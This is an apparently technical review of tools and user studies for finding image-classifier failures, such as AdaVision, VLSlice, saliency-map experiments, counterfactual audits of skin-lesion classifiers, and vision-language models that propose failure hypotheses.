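When someone runs out of topics, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggests more. It completes prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of [object]", and later prompts include the topics that have produced the most failures so far. The person chooses which suggestions to explore.

Gao and colleagues tested the steering separately on 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana", with 100 photos each. Once the search had found a few failures, it found more of them much faster than a search based on words alone.

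AdaVision deliberately retrieves examples that support the user's guess about a failure. This collects failures efficiently, but it makes the model look worse on almost any topic than it is. A developer who has seen ten missed stop signs in a row still doesn't know how many similar signs the model detects.

### Forty people with and without the extra help

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a large ImageNet classifier, on bananas and brooms, two classes on which it was about 90% accurate. Another sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning program on scenes from kitchens and elementary schools.

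Each participant did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, in random order and with a different category each time. One round used AdaVision, and the other used a reduced version that still searched by words and ran the model but did not sort the results, suggest topics or use earlier failures to guide the search. The researchers counted a topic as a bug once a participant had found 10 failures in it, or 8 for the object detector.

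| | AdaVision | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Found two or more bugs | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

People also found nearly twice as many individual failures with AdaVision, and the difference was statistically significant for all three kinds of model. For example, they found that the classifier tends to label images of kitchen countertops "microwave" and images of witch's hats "cauldron". Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

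People could test their guesses in both rounds, so the experiment measures how much the extra help adds to testing, but not how much testing itself helps.

The definition of a bug is also loose, since a topic with ten failures could have an ordinary failure rate. ViT-H/14 fails on only 1.3% of the photos that best match a plain phrase such as "a photo of a banana". Even at that rate, someone who searched through about 750 photos would expect to find 10 failures, and AdaVision does much of that searching automatically.

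### Do the topics hold up on new photos?

To check this for ImageNet classifiers, Gao and colleagues took the five AdaVision topics with the most failures for each of six objects and searched LAION-5B again using only each topic's text. For each topic, they kept the first 50 matching photos, excluded any that people had already seen during testing, and counted how often the model named something not in the photo.

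The researchers did the same for 30 groups from Domino, the slice discovery algorithm, using two programs to write the captions. AdaVision users had tested only ViT-H/14, but the researchers also tried the users' topics on ResNet-50. Domino, by contrast, grouped each model's own errors.

| Search phrase | ViT-H/14 failures | ResNet-50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The object's name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
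| Domino, first caption program | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second caption program | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The failure rates for AdaVision topics were 2.2 to 3.9 times as high as those for Domino's captions. For ViT-H/14, AdaVision's rates were 27 points above the rate for the plain phrase, so the average topic would pass the 20-point test that Johnson and colleagues used. People therefore found real weaknesses, even though they saw mostly failures during the search.

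Some of Domino's captions sounded convincing but described photos that the classifier usually got right. For example, it got only 10% of photos matching "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" wrong. An AdaVision user who tried that topic would have seen the model succeed repeatedly and could have tried another.

It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from testing. Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation photos per class, of which ViT-H/14 got about six wrong, while AdaVision searched five billion. Two programs wrote Domino's captions, and the researchers left out 62% of one program's captions and 33% of the other's because they were nonsense or did not mention the object. People looking at the same groups of photos might have written better captions. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six objects.

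A direct test would show two groups of people the same failures, let only one group search for more photos, and then check everyone's hypotheses on new images. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cabrera and colleagues ran such a test.

AdaVision also depends on CLIP to find photos that match a description. Gao and colleagues expect CLIP to work less well for medical or satellite images. It also retrieves worse matches as descriptions become more complex, especially if they involve several relations between objects. A developer who suspects a failure on "a child handing a cup to an adult" may spend most of the session marking photos as off-topic.

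### Fixing what people found

To see whether the failures could improve the classifier, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 (trained it further) on 600 photos, 20 from each of the 30 topics. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary photos of the same six objects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test photos | Before | Ordinary photos | AdaVision photos |
|---|---|---|---|
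| New LAION-5B photos for the 30 topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Google photos for the same topics | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 19 control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The six objects in five other test sets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

Training the model on photos that matched people's topics raised its accuracy on the 30 topics by 18.6 points. Ordinary photos produced a little over half of that gain, so part of the problem was that the model's original training data had too few web photos of these objects. The rest of the gain came from choosing photos that matched the topics. The eyeglasses experiment had the same pattern.

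The control topics test whether fine-tuning fixed one failure by creating another. The classifier often labeled a lemon next to a cup of tea as "consommé", a clear soup. Fine-tuning could have taught it to answer "lemon" whenever it saw such a cup, so the researchers tested it on real consommé and on other lookalikes, such as microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on these control topics did not fall.

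This was one round of repairs on six objects, using a model from before 2023. *VISLIX* describes a similar attempt to repair a person detector, using training photos that resembled eight groups experts had saved. The detector's score rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, whereas further training on the original data lowered it to 0.727.

### Looking for the pictures that don't fit

*VLSlice* has a feature that works directly against confirmation bias. *VLSlice* tests which pictures CLIP itself associates with an idea, so there are no correct labels to compare with.

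Suppose the idea is "CEO". The tool takes the 3,000 pictures that best match "a photo of a person" and ranks them twice, first by how well they match that phrase and then by how well they match "a photo of a CEO". Each picture's score is the change in its percentile. One that rises from the 60th percentile to the 85th scores +0.25, which means CLIP rates it as more CEO-like than most pictures that fit "person" about equally well.

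The tool groups pictures that look alike and have similar scores. A user who spots a theme, such as people in glasses, collects some of these groups into a slice and names it. The user can then request more groups that look similar to the slice, or only those whose average score has the opposite sign, which the researchers call counterfactual clusters.

In one example, a user collected people with glasses who all scored above zero. The similar groups contained more high-scoring people with glasses, which seemed to confirm that CLIP associates glasses with being a CEO. But the counterfactual groups contained people with glasses who scored below zero. Nearly everyone in the first set looked masculine and nearly everyone in the second looked feminine, so "glasses" was the wrong description.

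The researchers randomly assigned 22 people with training or experience in AI to *VLSlice* or to a simpler tool, ListSort, which showed the same pictures in order of score. Each person spent 15 minutes on pictures of people and the idea "CEO", and 15 minutes on pictures of houses and the idea "nice".

People using *VLSlice* collected about 85 more pictures per task than people using ListSort. Their slices were also more coherent, and other people were better at picking out pictures that the researchers had slipped into them. The F1 for picking these out was 0.59 with *VLSlice* and 0.42 with ListSort on the first task, and 0.46 and 0.20 on the second. The tools did not differ significantly in how many slices people made or how many suitable pictures they overlooked.

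Several ListSort users created a slice called "formal wear" that contained only masculine-looking people in suits. One *VLSlice* user began the same way, but after looking at the counterfactual groups, renamed the slice "men in suits" and searched separately for women's formal clothes. ListSort users still rated the coherence of their own slices at 5.09 out of 7, not far below the 5.64 that *VLSlice* users gave theirs, so they had little sense that anything was wrong.

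This is the best controlled evidence that showing people contrary examples helps, but it concerns how well a name fits a set of pictures. Nobody checked the users' conclusions about CLIP on pictures outside the 3,000. ListSort also lacked grouping, filters and text search, so the counterfactual groups may account for only part of the difference.

When the correct labels are known, a tool can show a classifier's successes alongside its failures. *ESCAPE* (2023) does this for two classes at a time. The user selects a region on a map that groups similar images. If the classes are cats and dogs, four panels then show the cats classified as cats, the cats classified as dogs, the dogs classified as dogs, and the dogs classified as cats. In one region, all the photos contained cages, and the model had classified every animal as a cat. Someone who saw only the mistakes would have found dogs in cages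 and might have blamed the dogs' breed or size. Seeing the correctly classified cats in cages as well makes it easier to suspect that the model treats the cage as a sign of a cat.

In the interactive version of the method by Zhang et al., users choose which hypotheses to test, and the program finds the matching images and runs a statistical test. This relies even less on users' visual judgment and prevents them from leaving out matching images that the model classified correctly. But a user who never submits a rival explanation won't learn whether it fits the failures better.

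## Do heat maps and other explanations help people spot errors?

The tools in the previous section show people which images a model gets right and wrong, while explanation methods try to show why. The most common kind for images is the saliency map, a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction. Crowd workers in the Scalpel-HS study used these maps to name the objects behind a prediction. If the map for a photo the model labelled "wolf" is brightest over the snow, the model may have relied on the snow instead of the animal.

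Researchers have tested whether explanations help people with three tasks: deciding whether a single prediction is wrong, guessing which wrong label a model chose, and discovering that a model relies on a misleading cue. These tasks are easy to confuse, but success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

### What a heat map computes

The simplest saliency map shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score of the predicted class. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many copies of the image with random noise added. Extremal Perturbation looks for a small part of the image that keeps the score as high as possible on its own.

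Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, works with the coarse grid of features that a network computes in its last layers. In many networks, the class score is simply an average over the cells of this grid (leaving out a constant):

class score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Here e₁ is the evidence for the class in the first cell, and so on. Grad-CAM colours each cell according to its evidence. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that, for such networks, the map is an exact breakdown of the score by cell. With four cells, evidence of 8, 0, 0 and 0 gives a score of 2, and so does evidence of 2 in every cell. The map adds only the location of the evidence, so it can expose a mistake only if answers are more likely to be wrong when the evidence is in odd places.

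Explanations sometimes help people spot errors. The wolf example is real: an earlier team used an explanation method to show that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them, as *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recounts. Test accuracy can easily hide such a shortcut because test photos often contain the same snow as the training photos, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains.

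The airplane labelled "bird" is a harder case. Its map would probably be brightest over the wings and body, as it would be for a correctly labelled airplane. The model would be using the right part of the image but assigning the wrong label.

### Is this prediction wrong?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject the labels of ResNet-34, a standard network. About half judged photos from all of ImageNet, and the others judged only dogs, which the network had sorted into breeds. Everyone saw the photo, the label, the network's confidence, a short definition of the class and three typical photos of it. Most groups also saw one kind of explanation:

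- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map
- a map from a program that highlights the main object in any photo and knows nothing about the classifier
- the three training photos of the predicted class that the network's features placed closest to the photo in question

A third of the photos had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial versions of ordinary photos, also with wrong labels. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly, in percent.

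| Explanation | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Main-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar photos helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the main-object map did, and the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly. On dogs, people did significantly worse with similar photos or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. The dog task was very hard. Rejecting every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more than any group managed, though participants had no way of knowing that most labels were wrong.

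Similar images can help people spot errors. In one photo, the network mislabelled a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a lorikeet. The heat map only highlighted the bird, which people could already see. The three similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, however, the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, so they seemed to confirm the wrong label.

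The results for heat maps look better when the adversarial images are left out and the rest are weighted by how common they are in practice. With this weighting, a simple rule that accepted every ImageNet label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heat maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But people with the main-object map also beat the simple rule by roughly six points or more, even though that map is made without any information about the classifier and so cannot explain it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing attention to the object, or from people with this map rejecting more labels.

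Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photos were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. The groups are too small to prove much, but there is no sign in these results that expertise removes the heat map's disadvantage.

Developers of heat maps often grade them by how well the bright area matches the object's outline. In this experiment, that grade correlated at best weakly (0.22) with how well people judged the labels. Other researchers ask people for their opinion, as in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), where 65 graduate students rated whether a map made them trust the model's classification. A map that makes a wrong label look trustworthy would score well on such a scale.

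### A test on 303,768 decisions

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps contain information that could warn of a classifier's errors, before any person looks at them. They trained two networks to detect findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions, and between 47% and 66% of the findings it reported were false alarms.

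For each decision they computed how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If 90% of the heat falls on a chest that fills 60% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct report would have a higher enrichment than a randomly chosen false alarm. At the training hospital, the figures for the two networks were 48% and 52%, where chance would give 50%. The same comparison using the networks' own confidence gave 65% and 66%. Adding enrichment to a warning system that already used confidence did not improve it by more than about one percentage point at any site, and for one network it made the warnings in Hanoi worse. More concentrated maps went with correct reports there, but had gone slightly more often with false alarms at the training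 hospital.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the reports lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%.

No radiologist read the maps in this study. A radiologist could notice more than whether the heat falls on the chest, such as a brightest point on the wrong part of a lung. But in about 31% of the better network's correct reports at Stanford, the brightest point missed the area that radiologists had outlined. A reader who treated a misplaced bright point as a sign of error would wrongly doubt those reports.

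Some of the trouble comes from poor maps, which can be improved. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) corrected maps that image distortion had made unreliable, and people did better at their tasks with the corrected maps.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

An explanation can also lead people to accept a classifier's mistake, a problem researchers call over-reliance. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 623 members of the public, who judged whether photos showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photos, and the classifier was right on 10 of them. Some people saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar photos with the same label, or a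 written explanation from GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023.

The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy gained or lost with this help.

| Explanation | All photos | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photos | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

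Written explanations gave the best results in the first column because they made people follow the classifier more often, and the classifier was usually right. But they gave the worst results in the last column, the only one that matters to someone looking for the classifier's errors. This harm was statistically significant compared with giving no explanation. Grad-CAM had little effect.

In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. Explanations like this rarely invented anything, but they applied genuine medical criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present, and a person without medical training had no way to notice. GPT-4V wrote them after being given the classifier's answer, so they supported that answer whether or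 not it was right.

Similar photos did slightly more harm here than a prediction alone, although they had helped with ImageNet. The difference may be because most people can tell a bee-eater from a lorikeet, but may mistake a harmless mole for a melanoma when they see it next to three melanomas.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed their own diagnoses for photos of various skin diseases. According to Xu and colleagues, written explanations did not mislead them in the same way, and they benefited whether the classifier was right or wrong. Their expertise may explain this, but their task was also much harder. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

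Medical training doesn't always protect people either. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

### Which wrong label did the model choose?

Someone who understands why a classifier fails should be able to predict its mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020) tested this with 150 crowd workers in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* Each worker saw a photo that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified, together with the correct label, and picked the classifier's answer from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five heat maps, made with Extremal Perturbation, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

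In the first experiment, workers with heat maps were right 73% of the time and workers without them 81% of the time. However, the two conditions used different photos, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed both problems by showing the same 200 photos to two separate groups of workers. Accuracy was again lower with heat maps (63%) than without them (73%).

The effect depended on the type of mistake, which the researchers had judged by eye:

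| Apparent reason for the mistake | Photos | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong class looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The model relied on the setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The model chose another object in the photo | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |

The other six photos had doubtful labels. The two losses were significant and the two small gains were not, though both gains also appeared in the first experiment. This pattern makes sense because a bright patch on the sofa is a useful hint when a photo contains a dog and a sofa, but when the classifier has confused two similar animals, the heat map just highlights the animal.

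The reason the maps made people worse is less clear. When the alternatives are random, a worker can often find the answer by asking what the photo resembles, much as people did with adversarial images. Five unfamiliar maps may have distracted workers from this simple method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment with a similar result. In it, 1,150 participants saw a few of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new images. Those given deliberately uninformative explanations did worse than those given none.

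### Does the model rely on a misleading cue?

Heat maps should be strongest at this task, because a cue such as snow or a hospital's tag on an X-ray has a location. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by adding a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a model depended on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

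Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them that the model might rely on a misleading cue. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested a method called TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects a class, and a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

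| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, defective model | Told, sound model | Told, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations are ineffective if the user doesn't already suspect the cue. That conclusion is a little too strong for SmoothGrad and TCAV, since people who had not been warned rated the defective model one point lower than the sound one. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a developer who feels neutral about a model will probably release it.

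The maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. For dog photos with a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. A person who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told which model relied on it. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes, as the researchers did to select their models, tests this directly.

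A heat map can't highlight a cue that the image doesn't contain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to the training photos, so it labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow. A Grad-CAM heat map of that photo could not reveal the reason. The paper's method found the reason by tracing the prediction back to the most influential training photo and then to the pixels that mattered there.

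*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagreed with Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposed a score for how well an explanation method distinguishes models with such a cue from models without one. A method could score well and still be hard for people to use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people judged models with the help of heat maps. According to a NeurIPS review of the paper, they relied mainly on wrong predictions rather than unexpected explanations, so they would probably have accepted a model that gave right answers for bad reasons.

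### Eighteen practitioners and a bird classifier

Developers rarely work with a single heat map. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, built a tool with several kinds of explanation and watched 18 machine learning practitioners use it for an hour each. The model sorted photos into ten species of bird, and the researchers had planted faults in it. For example, every training photo of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model had learned to use cacti to identify the species. It also associated pine grosbeaks with the color red, though only the males are red.

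The tool showed SmoothGrad maps for right and wrong predictions side by side. It also listed features that crowd workers had named on the maps, such as "cactus" or "red crown". For each feature, it showed how often the feature appeared with each predicted species and how often those predictions were correct. Users could also search for a feature themselves.

Practitioners identified 3.5 faults on average, and one found seven. The average excludes three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two because they did not want to search for faults through the model's features. A fault received full credit only if the practitioner also proposed a sensible remedy. These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group without explanations. The researchers also brought up four failures towards the end of each session, so the practitioners did not find everything unaided.

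People typically formed a suspicion from a few heat maps and then checked it against more images or the feature counts, or they started with the counts and then looked at individual maps. The counts were good for finding frequent problems, such as the cactus, but individual photos were better for rare ones. The classifier mistook one goldfinch for a pine grosbeak because the lighting made it look red, and no list of features would have included the lighting.

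Some participants wrongly assumed that whatever the map highlighted on a correct prediction was a good feature, and that whatever it highlighted on a wrong one was bad. Others settled on a cause after looking at very few images. One decided that the model was biased by colour in general, looked at several species to confirm this, and never worked out which colours and species were affected. Hardly anyone thought to check whether correct predictions were made for bad reasons until the researchers prompted them, although some found such cases by chance while investigating something else.

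### Changing a picture until the diagnosis changes

A heat map shows which part of an image affected the classifier's answer, but not what about that part mattered. A counterfactual image, which is a copy edited just enough to change the classifier's answer, shows what mattered but not where. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) recommend counterfactual images especially for medicine, because the important information in medical images is often a texture or structure rather than an object with clear edges.

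The most thorough use of them is an audit of five skin-lesion classifiers by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which a journal published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps for consumers. The audit worked like this:

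1. For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to alter a photo realistically while pushing the classifier's answer towards "benign" or "malignant". They penalised changes that did not affect the answer.
2. The generator made a benign and a malignant version of each photo. The researchers discarded pairs that failed to get opposite answers or had visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.
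4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and in which direction, over thousands of images.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and four of them consistently treated it as a sign of cancer, as dermatologists do. But the dermatologists also noticed differences that should have little to do with the diagnosis, such as the texture of the surrounding skin, hairs, and a pink tint over the whole picture. For one classifier, they noted the tint in 42% of close-up image pairs.

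Colour is easy to change by itself, so the researchers could check this finding without the generator. They shifted the tint of 20,260 photos and ran the classifiers again. A pinker tint moved one classifier's answers towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists had seen. Lighting or a camera's colour settings could therefore change a diagnosis. A heat map would probably not have revealed this, because a tint covers the whole image.

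The audit could also suggest reasons for individual errors. One app called a harmless lesion malignant, and the benign version of the image had more prominent grooves in the skin around the lesion. This suggests that the app had counted smooth skin as evidence of cancer.

The evidence has limits. Colour was the only feature the researchers could change on its own to verify its effect. Their generators sometimes darkened the skin around a lesion, and the researchers could not tell from the pairs whether the classifier was reacting to skin tone or to poor lighting. Dermatologists can report only differences they notice and can describe. The audit also had no comparison group that searched for the same faults with heat maps or without explanations. It found what the classifiers respond to, not how often they fail. To learn how many patients a pink tint affects, researchers would still have to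 compare accuracy on pinker and less pink photos.

### What people compare, and when

Similar photos and counterfactual pairs give people a second image to compare with the first. The comparison helps when people can see the difference and know what it means. A dermatologist can name a change in pigment, and almost anyone can see that two birds have different patterns. When people lack that knowledge, as with dog breeds or moles, the comparison may only reassure them.

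The choice of images matters as much as the type of explanation. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) objects that many experiments show people only images that contain the planted fault. A developer with 50,000 photos has to find those images first, so the experiments make explanations look more useful than they are. Two tools try to solve this problem:

- *Shared Interest* (2022) compares each heat map with the area that people marked as important, and lets a developer sort thousands of images by how well the two agree.
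- Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add up the heat over named parts of many images, such as the eyes of chihuahuas. If a watermark gets a large share across a whole class, the total shows it without anyone inspecting the maps one by one.

Both need outlines of the relevant objects or parts, and errors in the maps affect the results of both. The maps can highlight a tag in every image even when the model doesn't rely on it, and adding them up would make that false alarm more convincing.

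It is easier to change when people see the classifier's answer. In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, some people gave their own answer before seeing the classifier's, while others saw the classifier's answer from the start. When the classifier was wrong, those who saw its answer first did worse, among both physicians and the public. A team looking for errors can hide the predicted label until a person has written down what the image shows. The team can then use a program to list the disagreements, and save explanations for when someone wants to know what caused them.

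## Which of the human steps can vision-language models take over?

Generative AI can now do many of the tasks that researchers used to give to crowds, as Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio observe in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of 12 years of crowdsourcing research. Much of the search for a classifier's errors consists of such tasks. The search has five steps: choosing images, recognising mistakes, describing what they share, finding more examples and verifying the description. Programs built on vision-language models now attempt all five, but do some much better than others.

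### Choosing images

People can look at a few hundred images at most, so a program has to choose which group to show them. Yu and colleagues developed a method that searches for a group that contains many errors and is coherent. Domino clusters images and relies on the clusters having a theme, whereas this method includes coherence in the objective it maximises.

It first links each image to its k nearest neighbours, using CLIP embeddings. The coherence of a group, which the paper calls manifold compactness, is

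compactness = links between images in the group / number of images in the group

Suppose k is 10 and a group of 50 photos has 300 links inside it. Its compactness is 6, meaning that on average six of a photo's ten nearest neighbours are also in the group. Compactness would be close to 0 for 50 errors scattered over the whole collection.

A solver then looks for the group, up to a fixed size, with the highest

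score = total loss of the images in the group + λ × links inside the group

An image has a high loss when the classifier gives its true class a low score, and λ sets the weight given to coherence. The group can include images that the classifier got right if enough of their neighbours are also in it.

On the benchmark that came with Domino, 47% to 61% of the first ten images from Yu and colleagues' method belonged to the known failure, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. They also tried the method on models without planted errors. A hair-colour classifier was right on 76.4% of blond people but only 33.8% of the group the method found, and the sampled photos from that group all showed men. For a detector of pedestrians and traffic lights, the sampled photos all showed night scenes.

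The method returns pictures without describing them. The researchers themselves noticed the men and the darkness by looking at a handful of photos from one group. The program had selected that group partly for its errors, so someone would still have to test the detector on night photos in general.

Other programs also generate the test cases. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to write questions about images that another model will get wrong, and adapts the questions to the failures it finds. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger vision-language model probes a small one and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses. The developers started the catalogue with weaknesses they suspected. Over several rounds, the program rewrote every entry they had supplied and added kinds of failure that those entries didn't cover, such as gibberish arithmetic.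 An automated search can therefore go beyond people's first guesses, although both projects tested models that answer in words, not classifiers with a fixed list of classes.

### Recognising a mistake

If a collection has no labels, a person or a model has to judge whether each prediction is right. By Kisel and colleagues' new labels for ImageNet, GPT-4o was right on 82.4% of the photos and EVA-02, the strongest conventional classifier, on 90.0%. EVA-02 made only about 3,100 mistakes on the 31,250 photos. If GPT-4o had checked all of EVA-02's answers, it would have wrongly flagged at least 2,400 correct ones, because EVA-02 was right and GPT-4o wrong on at least that many photos.

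But GPT-4o did better than EVA-02 where the original labels were wrong. On 1,894 photos with a single listed object that contradicted the original label, GPT-4o was right 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels and may have learned their mistakes.

The researchers then asked annotators to recheck photos where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The annotators saw the old label, the new label and the answers of two models, without knowing which was which. In about half of the disputed photos that had a single label, they replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. So the model found many mistakes that careful people had missed, but a program that accepted all its corrections would have been wrong about as often as right.

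GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are more accurate. Kang and colleagues found that some already answer questions about images better than people do. A model could sensibly check every image, with people reviewing only those where it disagrees with the classifier. People would then miss any mistake that the model and the classifier both make.

### Describing what the mistakes share

Language models can now write the hypotheses that students wrote in Johnson and colleagues' study. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, have one do so without seeing any images:

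1. A program translates the classifier's internal features into the embedding space of a vision-language model.
2. It averages the embeddings of the correctly classified images in a class, and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones.
3. It retrieves the 100 or 200 captions closest to this difference. They describe what the successes have and the failures lack.
4. GPT-4o reads the captions and suggests which attributes the classifier depends on.
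5. The program collects the images that match each attribute least. If their error rate is at least 10 points above that of the class, the hypothesis stands.

One classifier detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat them with a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray. *LADDER* found that the classifier recognised about 98% of the cases with a tube but 31% of those without, so it was largely detecting patients who were already receiving treatment.

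The quality of the captions affects the results. On ordinary photos, descriptions written by a vision-language model worked about as well as the usual captions, but on chest X-rays, radiologists' reports gave better results than descriptions from two specialised medical models.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses tags instead of sentences. GPT first proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as "pose" or "lighting". It then tags every image for each attribute, which takes about 30 minutes for 10,000 images. A program goes through the combinations of up to three tags, drops those with fewer than 10 images, and reports those on which the classifier's accuracy is more than 20 points below average. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, it reported 1,086 combinations. One was white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which the classifier confused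 with polar bears.

Each tag combination includes successes as well as failures, but with so many combinations, some will look bad by chance.

The combinations also overlap, so they aren't 1,086 separate problems. When Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on 20 photos of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that group rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose slightly on groups that shared one of the tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the rest.

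People can also decide in advance what the descriptions should cover. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), people define the dimensions that matter for the model's intended use, and CLIP assigns each image a value on each dimension. This search can't find weaknesses outside those dimensions, but any weakness it finds is described in terms the developers chose.

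GH-ESD, which Zhang et al. released in December 2025, tests models that find and outline objects rather than classifiers of whole images. For a bicycle detector, a language model first uses general knowledge to list reasons why such a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model then describes individual regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. In the paper's main test, the general hypotheses were far more useful, scoring 0.62 alone compared with 0.21 for those from the images. Both together scored 0.73. A language model could evidently guess most of the failures people had listed for that test without any information from the images.

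### Finding more examples

For each hypothesis, GH-ESD goes through every object the detector found or missed, and every false alarm. It gives a vision-language model the image, the location of the region and the hypothesis, and restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". Before answering, the model assigns each word a raw score, which the program converts into a matching score between 0 and 1:

match = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

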